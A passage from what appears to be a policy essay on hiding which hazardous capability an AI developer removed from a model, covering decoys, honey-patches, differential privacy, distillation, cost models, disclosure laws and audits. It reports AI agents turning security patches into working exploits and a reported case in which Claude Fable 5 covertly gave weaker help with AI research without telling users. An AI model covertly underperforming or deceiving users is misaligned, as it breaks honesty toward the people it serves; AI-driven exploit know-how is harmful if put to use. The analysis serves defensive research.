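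Disguising more of the information would have helped Firefox only slightly. Removing the author's name reduced the exposure added by the classifier by eight days on average. Barth and colleagues instead recommended keeping fixes private until release, although this means fewer people test them. An AI developer can easily train a removal in private, but other clues could still leak out. An observer might notice that the developer stopped publishing one of its biology scores or thanked a biosecurity team in the release notes. Each clue may be weak, but an observer could combine them, as the Firefox classifier did with its own weak clues.

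### Using AI to read patches

Some software companies fix flaws without announcing the fixes. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) describes how these silent fixes are hard to spot among new features, performance improvements and version updates, and compares how well language models and AI agents find them. *What Do They Fix?* (2025) uses language models to sort security patches by the kind of memory bug they fix, which is similar to identifying the subject area of a capability removed from a model.

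Silent fixes are harder to spot in compiled programs, which people can't easily read. In *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection*, Li (2025) tested how well 19 models detect security fixes, using 19,448 compiled patches. Prompting alone worked poorly. Models fine-tuned on pseudo-code, a reconstruction that resembles the original source code, were on average 17 percentage points more accurate than models fine-tuned on the raw machine instructions. Changes to a model's weights are even harder to read than machine instructions, and this should help a developer hide a removal. But tools that describe activation differences in words, like those Minder and colleagues used, make such changes easier to read, much as pseudo-code does for compiled programs.

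Once an attacker has found a fix, AI can often work out how to trigger the flaw it repaired. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the fixes for 100 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent could examine and run the kernel version from just before each fix but had no internet access. It triggered 56 of the flaws on its first run, and repeated runs raised the total to 64. On the first run, successful attempts took an average of 12 minutes and cost $2.49, while failed ones averaged 29 minutes and $5.96.

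At these prices, an attacker may not need to rank the changes. Firefox 3 received about 39 changes a day. If an attempt on an ordinary change costs as much as a failed attempt on a Linux flaw, an attacker could try all 39 for about $230 a day.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could exploit patched flaws as well as trigger them. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and it wrote working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first exploit took just under an hour, so an attacker who started when Mozilla published that fix could have had an exploit about 18 days before the fixed version came out. The model also worked from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, without the source code, and gained full control of the system with eight of them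 at an average cost of about $2,000. By contrast, in a 2020 analysis that the paper cites, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

The tests by Pu and by Xiao began with patches the researchers knew were security fixes. In the Windows test, the model also had Microsoft's short public description of each flaw. The results so far show how quickly AI can exploit a known fix, but not how well it can find one in a large batch.

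Attackers already use AI in this way, as Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) describes a tool that Google's researchers found on an attacker's server. The tool monitored widely used web applications. Whenever one received a security fix, the tool identified the code changes, wrote an exploit and launched it without human help.

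#### When the subject is enough

An attacker with an AI agent may not need the patch. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, received a private report of a flaw in it. He told an AI agent only to look at how the library handled file paths. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent found several related problems and built a working exploit in under a minute. About ten minutes after Madhavapeddy made the fix public, his web server received requests that tested for the same kind of flaw. Automated scanners send such requests all the time, so the fix may not have prompted them. But the agent's success led him to conclude that a rumour of a flaw seems to be enough for attackers, as quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026).

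This weakens the protection a developer gets from hiding the content of a removal but not its subject. An observer who learns that an update concerned a particular family of toxins can have an AI agent ask the old model thousands of questions about that family. But the agent would have to recognise which answers were dangerous, which is harder than checking whether an exploit works.

### Fake patches

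Avery and Spafford (2017), in *Ghost Patches*, proposed adding fake fixes alongside real ones. In the example on their poster, the real fix adds two numbers and stops if the result is negative. The fake fix adds another pair of numbers and, if the result is below 473, does more arithmetic. Both look like new safety checks, so an attacker has to investigate both. The researchers measured how long automated analysis took and how long the program took to run, since a fake check is useful only if it delays attackers much more than it slows the program.

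The method of Brumley and colleagues would eventually discard a fake check, because its last step runs each suspected exploit on the old program, where an input that fails a fake check does no harm. Their fastest approach found an exploit less than 12 seconds after the comparison. If ruling out each fake check took 12 seconds, 100 of them would delay the attacker by 20 minutes. The delay could be longer, because the method may try many paths through the program before it gives up on a check.

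Delaying attackers even briefly can protect software users, because they install the patch in the meantime. Under the Windows update schedule that Xiao and colleagues describe, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a group of managed devices, so fake patches that delayed attackers by a week would protect most of them. But an old copy of a model is just as dangerous a week later, so delaying an observer by a week achieves much less.

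*What is a chaff bug?* (Swinhoe, 2018) describes a proposal by New York University researchers to fill programs with bugs that look useful to an attacker but aren't. These *chaff bugs* avoid one weakness of fake patches because they are real bugs, so triggering one doesn't immediately expose it as a decoy. However, one of the researchers, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, told CIO Dive that the bugs look artificial and that hackers "would know better". The bugs could also waste the time of honest security researchers.

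A model developer could copy this idea by planting harmless but dangerous-sounding knowledge in a model before its first release, then removing it along with a real target later. Anyone who tested the old model would find the decoy knowledge there, so its removal would look genuine. But the developer would have to choose the decoys before knowing what it would need to hide, and any that looked artificial would do little to lower the probability an observer assigned to the real target.

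### Honey-patches

Attackers can also learn from how a patched server responds. If the server rejects an attack on a known flaw, they know the flaw is fixed and can move on to another server. *The Application of Deception to Software Security Patching*, Avery's doctoral dissertation, suggests having the patched server respond as if the flaw were still there.

Araujo and colleagues had developed this idea in 2014 under the name *honey-patches*. A server with a honey-patch recognises an attack on the old flaw and moves the attacker's session to an isolated, unpatched copy of the program with the real secrets removed. The attack seems to succeed, while the defender watches and can supply false information. A honey-patch hides which servers have the fix, so it can still work when the flaw is public knowledge.

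A company that runs its model on its own servers could send questions about the removed subject to a separate system that gives false answers. A honey-patch uses the old program as its decoy, but the company could not use the old model this way, because the old model's answers are what it wants to keep secret. The false answers would mislead honest users, as other planted falsehoods do, and an observer who had saved the old model's answers could notice that the new ones differ. The method would not work for an open-weight model, since anyone can run the old version on their own computer.

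### How removals differ from patches

A comparison tool can list the functions that a software patch changed, and an attacker can study one of them without understanding the rest. Training on several subjects changes many of the same weights, so subtracting the old weights from the new ones doesn't give a similar list. A removal in a large training update should therefore be harder to isolate than a Firefox fix among thousands of other changes. A batch of MEMIT edits is closer to a software patch, because an observer can separate it into individual names.

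Attackers can also check their guesses about software automatically by testing whether an input crashes the old program, and AI agents can use the result to correct their own mistakes. An observer of a model can measure whether it has lost some knowledge, but needs expertise to judge whether that knowledge was dangerous. Decoys that remove real knowledge are therefore more effective than fake patches. An attacker can find out that a fake patch fixed nothing by testing the old program, but comparing two models only confirms that the decoy knowledge was removed.

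Other differences favour the observer. A software attacker needs to find someone still running the old version, and companies can make that harder by distributing patches faster. Brumley and colleagues suggested sending everyone an encrypted patch and publishing the short key later, so that users could install the fix as soon as attackers could study it. Neither approach would help with open-weight models, because the observer has no reason to update the old copy.

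## What concealment costs and how the alternatives compare

Hiding a removal among 20 subjects may be practical, but hiding it among 200 is roughly ten times as burdensome and adds far less protection. Most of the burden probably comes from testing the extra removals and from the knowledge that users lose. Some alternatives are less burdensome, but the least burdensome work only for models that a company runs on its own servers. Concealment also makes it harder for the public to hold a developer to account, although the developer can still tell regulators and auditors in confidence what it removed.

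### A simple cost model

Suppose an update removes k subjects, of which one is the target and the rest are decoys. The total cost is

cost = k(a + e) + (k − 1)u + dh,

where

- a is the compute for one removal
- e is the cost of testing one removal, including attempts to restore the knowledge
- u is the value of the knowledge that users lose with each decoy
- d is the number of days the removal waits for a release, and h is the expected harm on each of those days.

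If a developer releases an update every 90 days and the need for removals arises evenly over time, removals are delayed by 45 days on average, and one in three is delayed by more than 60 days. The hazardous capability stays available during the delay.

The table assumes $1,000 for compute, $20,000 for testing, $50,000 for the lost knowledge and $5,000 for each day of delay. These prices are meant only to show how each part of the cost grows.

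| Subjects removed (k) | Uncertainty (bits) | First guess right | Compute | Testing | Lost knowledge | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | $2,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $225,000 | $317,000 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 5% | $20,000 | $400,000 | $950,000 | $225,000 | $1,595,000 |
| 200 | 7.6 | 0.5% | $200,000 | $4,000,000 | $9,950,000 | $225,000 | $14,375,000 |

The uncertainty is log₂ k, which is the best a developer can achieve, because it assumes that the observer finds every subject equally plausible. Each additional bit therefore requires twice as many subjects. At these prices, b bits of uncertainty cost

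$175,000 + $71,000 × 2ᵇ.

Going from four bits to five adds about $1.1 million, and from seven to eight adds $9.1 million. Different prices would change the totals, but the cost would still grow exponentially with the number of bits unless extra decoys were almost free.

Weak decoys raise the cost. If the target is five times as plausible as each decoy, lowering an observer's chance of guessing it to 5% takes 96 subjects instead of 20, and the total rises from $1.6 million to $7.0 million.

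#### How many decoys are worth paying for

If a correct first guess would cause L dollars of harm, the expected harm with k subjects is L/k. Each extra subject costs $71,000, so the total of harm and cost is lowest when k is about √(L/71,000). By this formula, 20 subjects is the best choice if L is about $28 million, and 200 is best if L is about $2.8 billion. The second figure is a very high estimate of the harm from revealing what an update removed, though a developer might accept it for a method that could start a pandemic.

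This calculation assumes the observer gets only one guess. If the observer can check every subject in turn, each decoy adds only half a check on average. If an AI agent can question the old model about a subject and recognise a dangerous answer for $10, a decoy that costs the developer $71,000 costs the observer $5. Decoys cost the observer more than the developer only if each check costs over $142,000, as it might if it required months of laboratory work.

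#### Which costs matter most

Lost knowledge is the largest cost in the table for 20 or more subjects, and the hardest to estimate. If the decoys removed nothing that anyone wanted, hiding the target among 20 subjects would cost $645,000 instead of $1.6 million. But the removal by Li and colleagues, which covered biology and computer security, also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1.5 percentage points. If 19 more removals each did the same damage and the losses added up, accuracy would fall to 28.5%, not far above guessing. Narrow decoys should do much less damage, and their side effects would partly overlap, but a developer would have to test them together to measure the total loss.

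Testing is also a recurring cost, because a developer that keeps the same decoys permanently must test every release to check that none of the removed knowledge has come back. With four releases a year, this would cost $1.6 million annually for 20 subjects and $16 million for 200.

The developer would make some other removals anyway. Each one in the batch that looks as worrying as the target replaces one decoy and saves about $71,000. Releasing updates twice as often would halve the average delay, but also double the number of test rounds and give observers more versions to compare.

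Delay matters more for a hosted model than for an open-weight one. When a company updates a hosted model and retires the old version, everyone loses access to the hazardous capability at once. With an open-weight model, people who already have the old version keep it, so a faster release protects only against those who would have downloaded the old version before the update.

### Differential privacy

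The table compares decoys with four other forms of protection.

| Method | What it can hide | Main cost | Works for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Which of the removed subjects is the target | Testing and lost knowledge | Yes |
| Differential privacy | The influence of any one training record | Accuracy | Yes |
| Truncated outputs | Small changes in token probabilities | Less detail for customers who use probabilities | No |
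| Distillation after unlearning | Perhaps some traces in the weights | Much of the compute of retraining | Yes |
| Withdrawing the old version | Answers that nobody saved | Disruption for customers | No |

For model training, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues define differential privacy as follows. A training method F is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible results,

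Pr[F(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

With a small ε, someone who sees the trained model can hardly tell whether the record was in the training data. The number δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. If a method has δ = 0 and protects one record with ε, it protects a group of g records with gε, so the protection weakens as the group grows.

Developers usually apply differential privacy during training. They limit the size of each record's gradient, then add random noise to the sum so that no single record stands out. This can make the model less accurate. In 2020 experiments, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a small model on about 900,000 tokens of text, including 50 copies of a planted phrase. Differential privacy reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next word from about 23% to 11.89% for ε = 5 and 13.34% for ε = 111.

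The planted phrase almost disappeared from the comparison between versions. Its differential score fell from 3.94 to 0.00045 with the smaller ε and 0.0021 with the larger. When the team ranked all possible two-word phrases by score, the first two words of the planted phrase dropped from first place to behind about 9.5 million others with the smaller ε and 850,000 with the larger.

But the private models were so poor that they mostly predicted very common words, so it isn't surprising that the phrase was hard to find. The formal guarantee didn't provide much of the protection either. With ε = 111, it allows a result to be about 10⁴⁸ times as likely with a record as without it. For a phrase that appears 50 times, the group version of the guarantee multiplies ε by 50, so even ε = 5 becomes 250. These accuracy figures come from one small model, so they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a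 large model would lose with differential privacy today.

A developer hiding a removal would face the same main problem even with a better training method. A capability usually depends on many training documents, so the developer would need to protect them as a group. If that protection were strong, a model trained without the documents would behave almost the same as one trained with them, so taking them out would not remove the capability. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues describe the same limit for additions: if differential privacy hides all the new data, the updated model can't be much more useful than the old one.

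#### Why weaker guarantees still fall short

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that recomputing a result without a deleted record can easily expose that record. If an organisation publishes the total of everyone's salaries before and after Alice leaves the dataset, subtracting one total from the other gives her exact salary. Group differential privacy would prevent this, but it rules out publishing exact totals, and an organisation could satisfy it by publishing one private result and then ignoring every deletion request.

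Of the definitions that Cohen and colleagues survey, a 2022 proposal by Gao and colleagues comes closest to what batching is meant to achieve. If Alice contributes two records and later deletes one, the definition lets other people learn that she deleted something, but not which record. Even this weaker rule forbids releasing exact totals, because the new total would depend on which record she deleted. A model that has really lost a capability has the same problem, since its answers depend on which one it lost.

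A deletion can also expose people who didn't request it. Suppose five people's salaries are $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and an organisation publishes the median, $30,000. If the person earning $50,000 leaves, and the organisation uses the lower of the two middle values, the new median reveals the $20,000 salary. For one specially designed task, Cohen and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting them one at a time. The result doesn't show that this would work on a language model, but it is a reason for caution if a developer fills its batches with deletions requested by outsiders, who could choose their requests to learn about the rest of the data.

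Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the remaining records. It assumes the attacker already knows what was deleted, so it would not help a developer keep the target secret.

### Truncating outputs and withdrawing old versions

A company that hosts its model can return only the few most likely next tokens instead of a probability for every possible token. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested this with an observer who had full access to the old version but saw only the top predictions of the new one. As the team reduced the number of predictions, the phrases the observer recovered looked less specific to the private text. With the same limit, a model that had continued training leaked more private text than one retrained from scratch. Limiting the old version's predictions too should reduce the leakage further, but the company would have to do this before the observer collects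 them.

The researchers call truncation promising because it doesn't make the model less useful, but customers who rely on full probabilities, for example to measure the model's confidence, would no longer get them. Truncation protects best against attacks that need precise probabilities, such as FUMA's comparison of losses. It doesn't stop an observer from asking both versions of the model how to grow a pathogen and reading the answers.

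Withdrawing the old version offers broader protection, because observers can then compare the new version only with saved answers from the old one. A hosted service loses little by doing this, although customers who built products on the old version need time to switch. If both versions remain available for 30 days, observers can compare them during that time. A sudden withdrawal could also suggest that the company found something dangerous, so retiring every version on a fixed schedule would be safer.

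Withdrawing the old version doesn't work for open weights, and it is unreliable even for models on users' own devices. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that some users will be slow to install the new version and others may have copied the old one.

#### Blocking a subject instead of removing it

A hosted service can also leave the weights alone and block dangerous questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models released in June 2026 that have the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, adds classifiers that detect questions in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lifts some of these restrictions for a small group of trusted partners.

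Blocking a subject with classifiers leaves no change in the weights to analyse, and the developer can introduce a block without waiting for the next model. The block reveals the broad subject, but if it covers most of hazardous biology, outsiders learn little about which method worried the developer most. A broad block hides this as a large set of decoys would, except that users still get an answer from the older model, and approved users can keep full access. However, classifiers also block some harmless questions, attackers may find ways around them, and anyone who obtained the weights would have the hazardous knowledge.

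### Distilling the unlearned model

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another (the teacher). Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to make removals harder to reverse. They first tested whether it was enough to match the behaviour of a model that had never learned the unwanted material. In one test, they trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone, then trained the first to give the same outputs as the second. The outputs matched almost perfectly, but the first model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

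An observer who could only query the first model would therefore find little sign of its past, while someone with the weights could discover it by fine-tuning. Starting the student from random weights largely avoids this, but costs a lot of compute. The team's method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead:

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
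2. It makes a copy and mixes noise into all the weights: new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise.
3. It trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model until most of the useful ability has returned.

A higher α damages the copy more, so the removal is more durable but the copy takes longer to repair. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, the copy keeps 40% of each weight's value and gets noise at 6% of the usual scale for a new model. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, models made with the strongest settings resisted relearning as well as models fully retrained on perfectly filtered data, and they took 60% to 80% of the compute. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

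The results were less clear on the hazardous subjects in WMDP. Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. UNDO made the removals more durable, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other methods offered similar trade-offs. The team thinks the copy needed more repair, since it trained on only 0.015% as much text as the original model.

#### Whether distillation hides the target

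Lee and colleagues designed UNDO to prevent relearning, and their main experiments tested only whether it did. They did not test whether an observer with the old and new versions of the model could tell what had been removed.

UNDO should help against some attacks on the weights. It changes every weight, so subtracting the old version would no longer give the neat pattern of a MEMIT edit. The repair might also smooth out the sharp bump in the loss that let FUMA's observer find a target. But the Gemma test added no noise (β was zero), so each weight in the damaged copy was exactly 0.75 times its value in the unlearned model. An observer who guessed this could multiply the old weights by 0.75 before subtracting them, which would leave the changes from the unlearning and the repair.

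Distillation will probably not hide a removal from someone who compares answers, because the student model copies the teacher's gaps. A developer that already plans to distil its model could add an unlearning step with little extra work, and one distillation could cover the target and all the decoys. The developer would still have to test every removal, and users would still lose the decoy knowledge.

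Camouflaging edits takes much less compute. Sun and colleagues describe the performance loss from their method as negligible, although their model became less accurate about the decoys. A second round of ordinary training before release can also weaken the traces of an edit, but it may restore the removed knowledge. Stronger protection tends to add more overhead, as it does when padding web traffic.

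### What developers must disclose

Secrecy about removals also harms the public, because people can't judge a decision they don't know about. Current US state laws require developers to publish information about major model updates but leave considerable room for secrecy. *California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions, among other details.

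Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The law doesn't require a list of removed capabilities. It also leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to report, so a narrow removal might not require a new report.

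Developers may redact a report to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets, which could cover the name of a capability targeted for removal. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But if a developer redacts a passage about biology only when it has removed something in biology, the redaction reveals the subject. Published results can also reveal it, for example if a biology risk rating falls after an update that supposedly changed very little.

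Decoys carry a legal risk that silence does not. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that removed 19 harmless subjects and one hazard, then announced that it had removed 20 serious hazards, could break this rule. It would be safer to say that the update removed 20 subjects and that the developer won't explain why it removed each one. It is less clear whether the rule would cover false answers that a developer trained its model to give.

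New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has nearly the same rules on modified models, misleading statements and redactions. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Both states keep incident reports out of their public records, so if a serious incident prompted a removal, the government could know about the incident without the public finding out.

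In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI make similar commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must complete a full risk management process before significantly updating a model with systemic risks. They should also revise their safety frameworks when a model changes significantly, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies submit information to the EU's AI Office, so they can explain a removal to a regulator without announcing it.

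### Confidential audits and public commitments

A developer could give an auditor the old and new models, the full list of changes, and the reason for each. The auditor could check that the targeted capability is gone, that the decoy changes did no more damage than the developer admits, and that none of the removals served a hidden commercial or political purpose. The public would see only the auditor's conclusions.

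An audit adds expense and lets more people know which removed subject was the target. If each of ten people independently had a 1% chance of leaking this in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%. The developer could reduce the risk by telling only one or two auditors which subject was the target and giving the rest just the list of removed subjects. The rest could still measure the damage to users, but they couldn't judge whether the decoys were necessary.

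A *cryptographic commitment* would stop the developer from changing its account later. The developer writes down the full list of changes, adds a long random string, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code:

code = hash(list + random string).

The developer publishes the hash code with the update and keeps the list of removed capabilities and the random string private. If it reveals them years later, anyone can recompute the code from them and confirm that the list is the original one. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different list that gives the same code. As in Chaum's mix, the random string stops an observer from testing guesses against the code.

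A commitment doesn't prove that the list is true or complete. A developer could leave out a removal, so an auditor would have to compare the list with the models before publication. The developer should also publish a code with every update, even one that removes nothing, so that publishing a code doesn't reveal a removal.

The developer could commit to each of the 20 changes separately, with a different random string for each. If a chemistry teacher complained that the model no longer understood an old dye, the developer could then prove that it had recorded this removal at the time, without revealing the other 19 changes. The developer should not say whether the dye was a decoy. It may never be safe to reveal the target of a removal from an open-weight model, since old copies can remain in use indefinitely. In that case, only the auditor could ever check the whole commitment.

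### The objection that hidden changes harm users

The reaction to Claude Fable 5 showed how strongly people can object to changes they can't see. According to the original version of its system card, the model would give less effective help with building frontier AI systems and wouldn't tell users when it did so. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers began to protest within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Others accused Anthropic of sabotaging its competitors while using its best model for its own research.

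Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect only about 0.03% of the model's traffic. It soon apologised and switched to visible restrictions, which tell users when an older model is answering. The company had disclosed the general policy from the start, in a 319-page document, but many critics objected that users wouldn't know when the policy affected them. A developer that announces "some removals" without listing them should expect the same complaint.

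Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that hidden changes threaten public confidence in all of a model's answers. A company could make its model less honest on one sensitive subject or less helpful to one group of people, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Once a company knows how to do this, governments might press it to do so for their own purposes. Decoys could create a similar risk, because a developer that routinely removes subjects without explanation could hide a politically motivated removal among them.

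Anthropic's original reasons for secrecy resemble the case for concealing a removal. The company said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that people can probe visible safeguards, so these must be stronger and take longer to build. Hidden safeguards could target fewer requests and would rarely affect harmless ones. Goldman reports that Anthropic expected more harmless requests to trigger the visible version while it improved the classifiers, so openness had a drawback for users too.

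The comparison with removals is imperfect because Fable 5 still had the restricted ability, and Anthropic could make the limits visible within days. If a developer reveals which pathogen method it removed from an open-weight model, it can't take that information back, and the harm could be far greater than the harm from a student's wrong answer. This is a good argument for hiding a few narrow, very dangerous targets. It is a weaker argument for decoys, which remove knowledge that was safe to share, and weaker still for planting false answers.

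A developer could reduce the harm by training the model to admit that it can't help with a removed subject, whether that subject was a target or a decoy. Users would then know not to rely on the model there. Observers who compare the two versions would probably find these gaps anyway, so the admission reveals less than it might seem to. They still wouldn't know which gap matters, and that uncertainty is the main protection that decoys offer.

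Forethought suggests that companies promise not to use hidden, conditional changes to a model's answers, and that employees should feel free to report violations. That promise would not cover capabilities removed from the weights. If a company extended the promise to cover these removals, it would need to disclose its use of decoys in advance, or the employees who chose the decoys would have good reason to report a violation.
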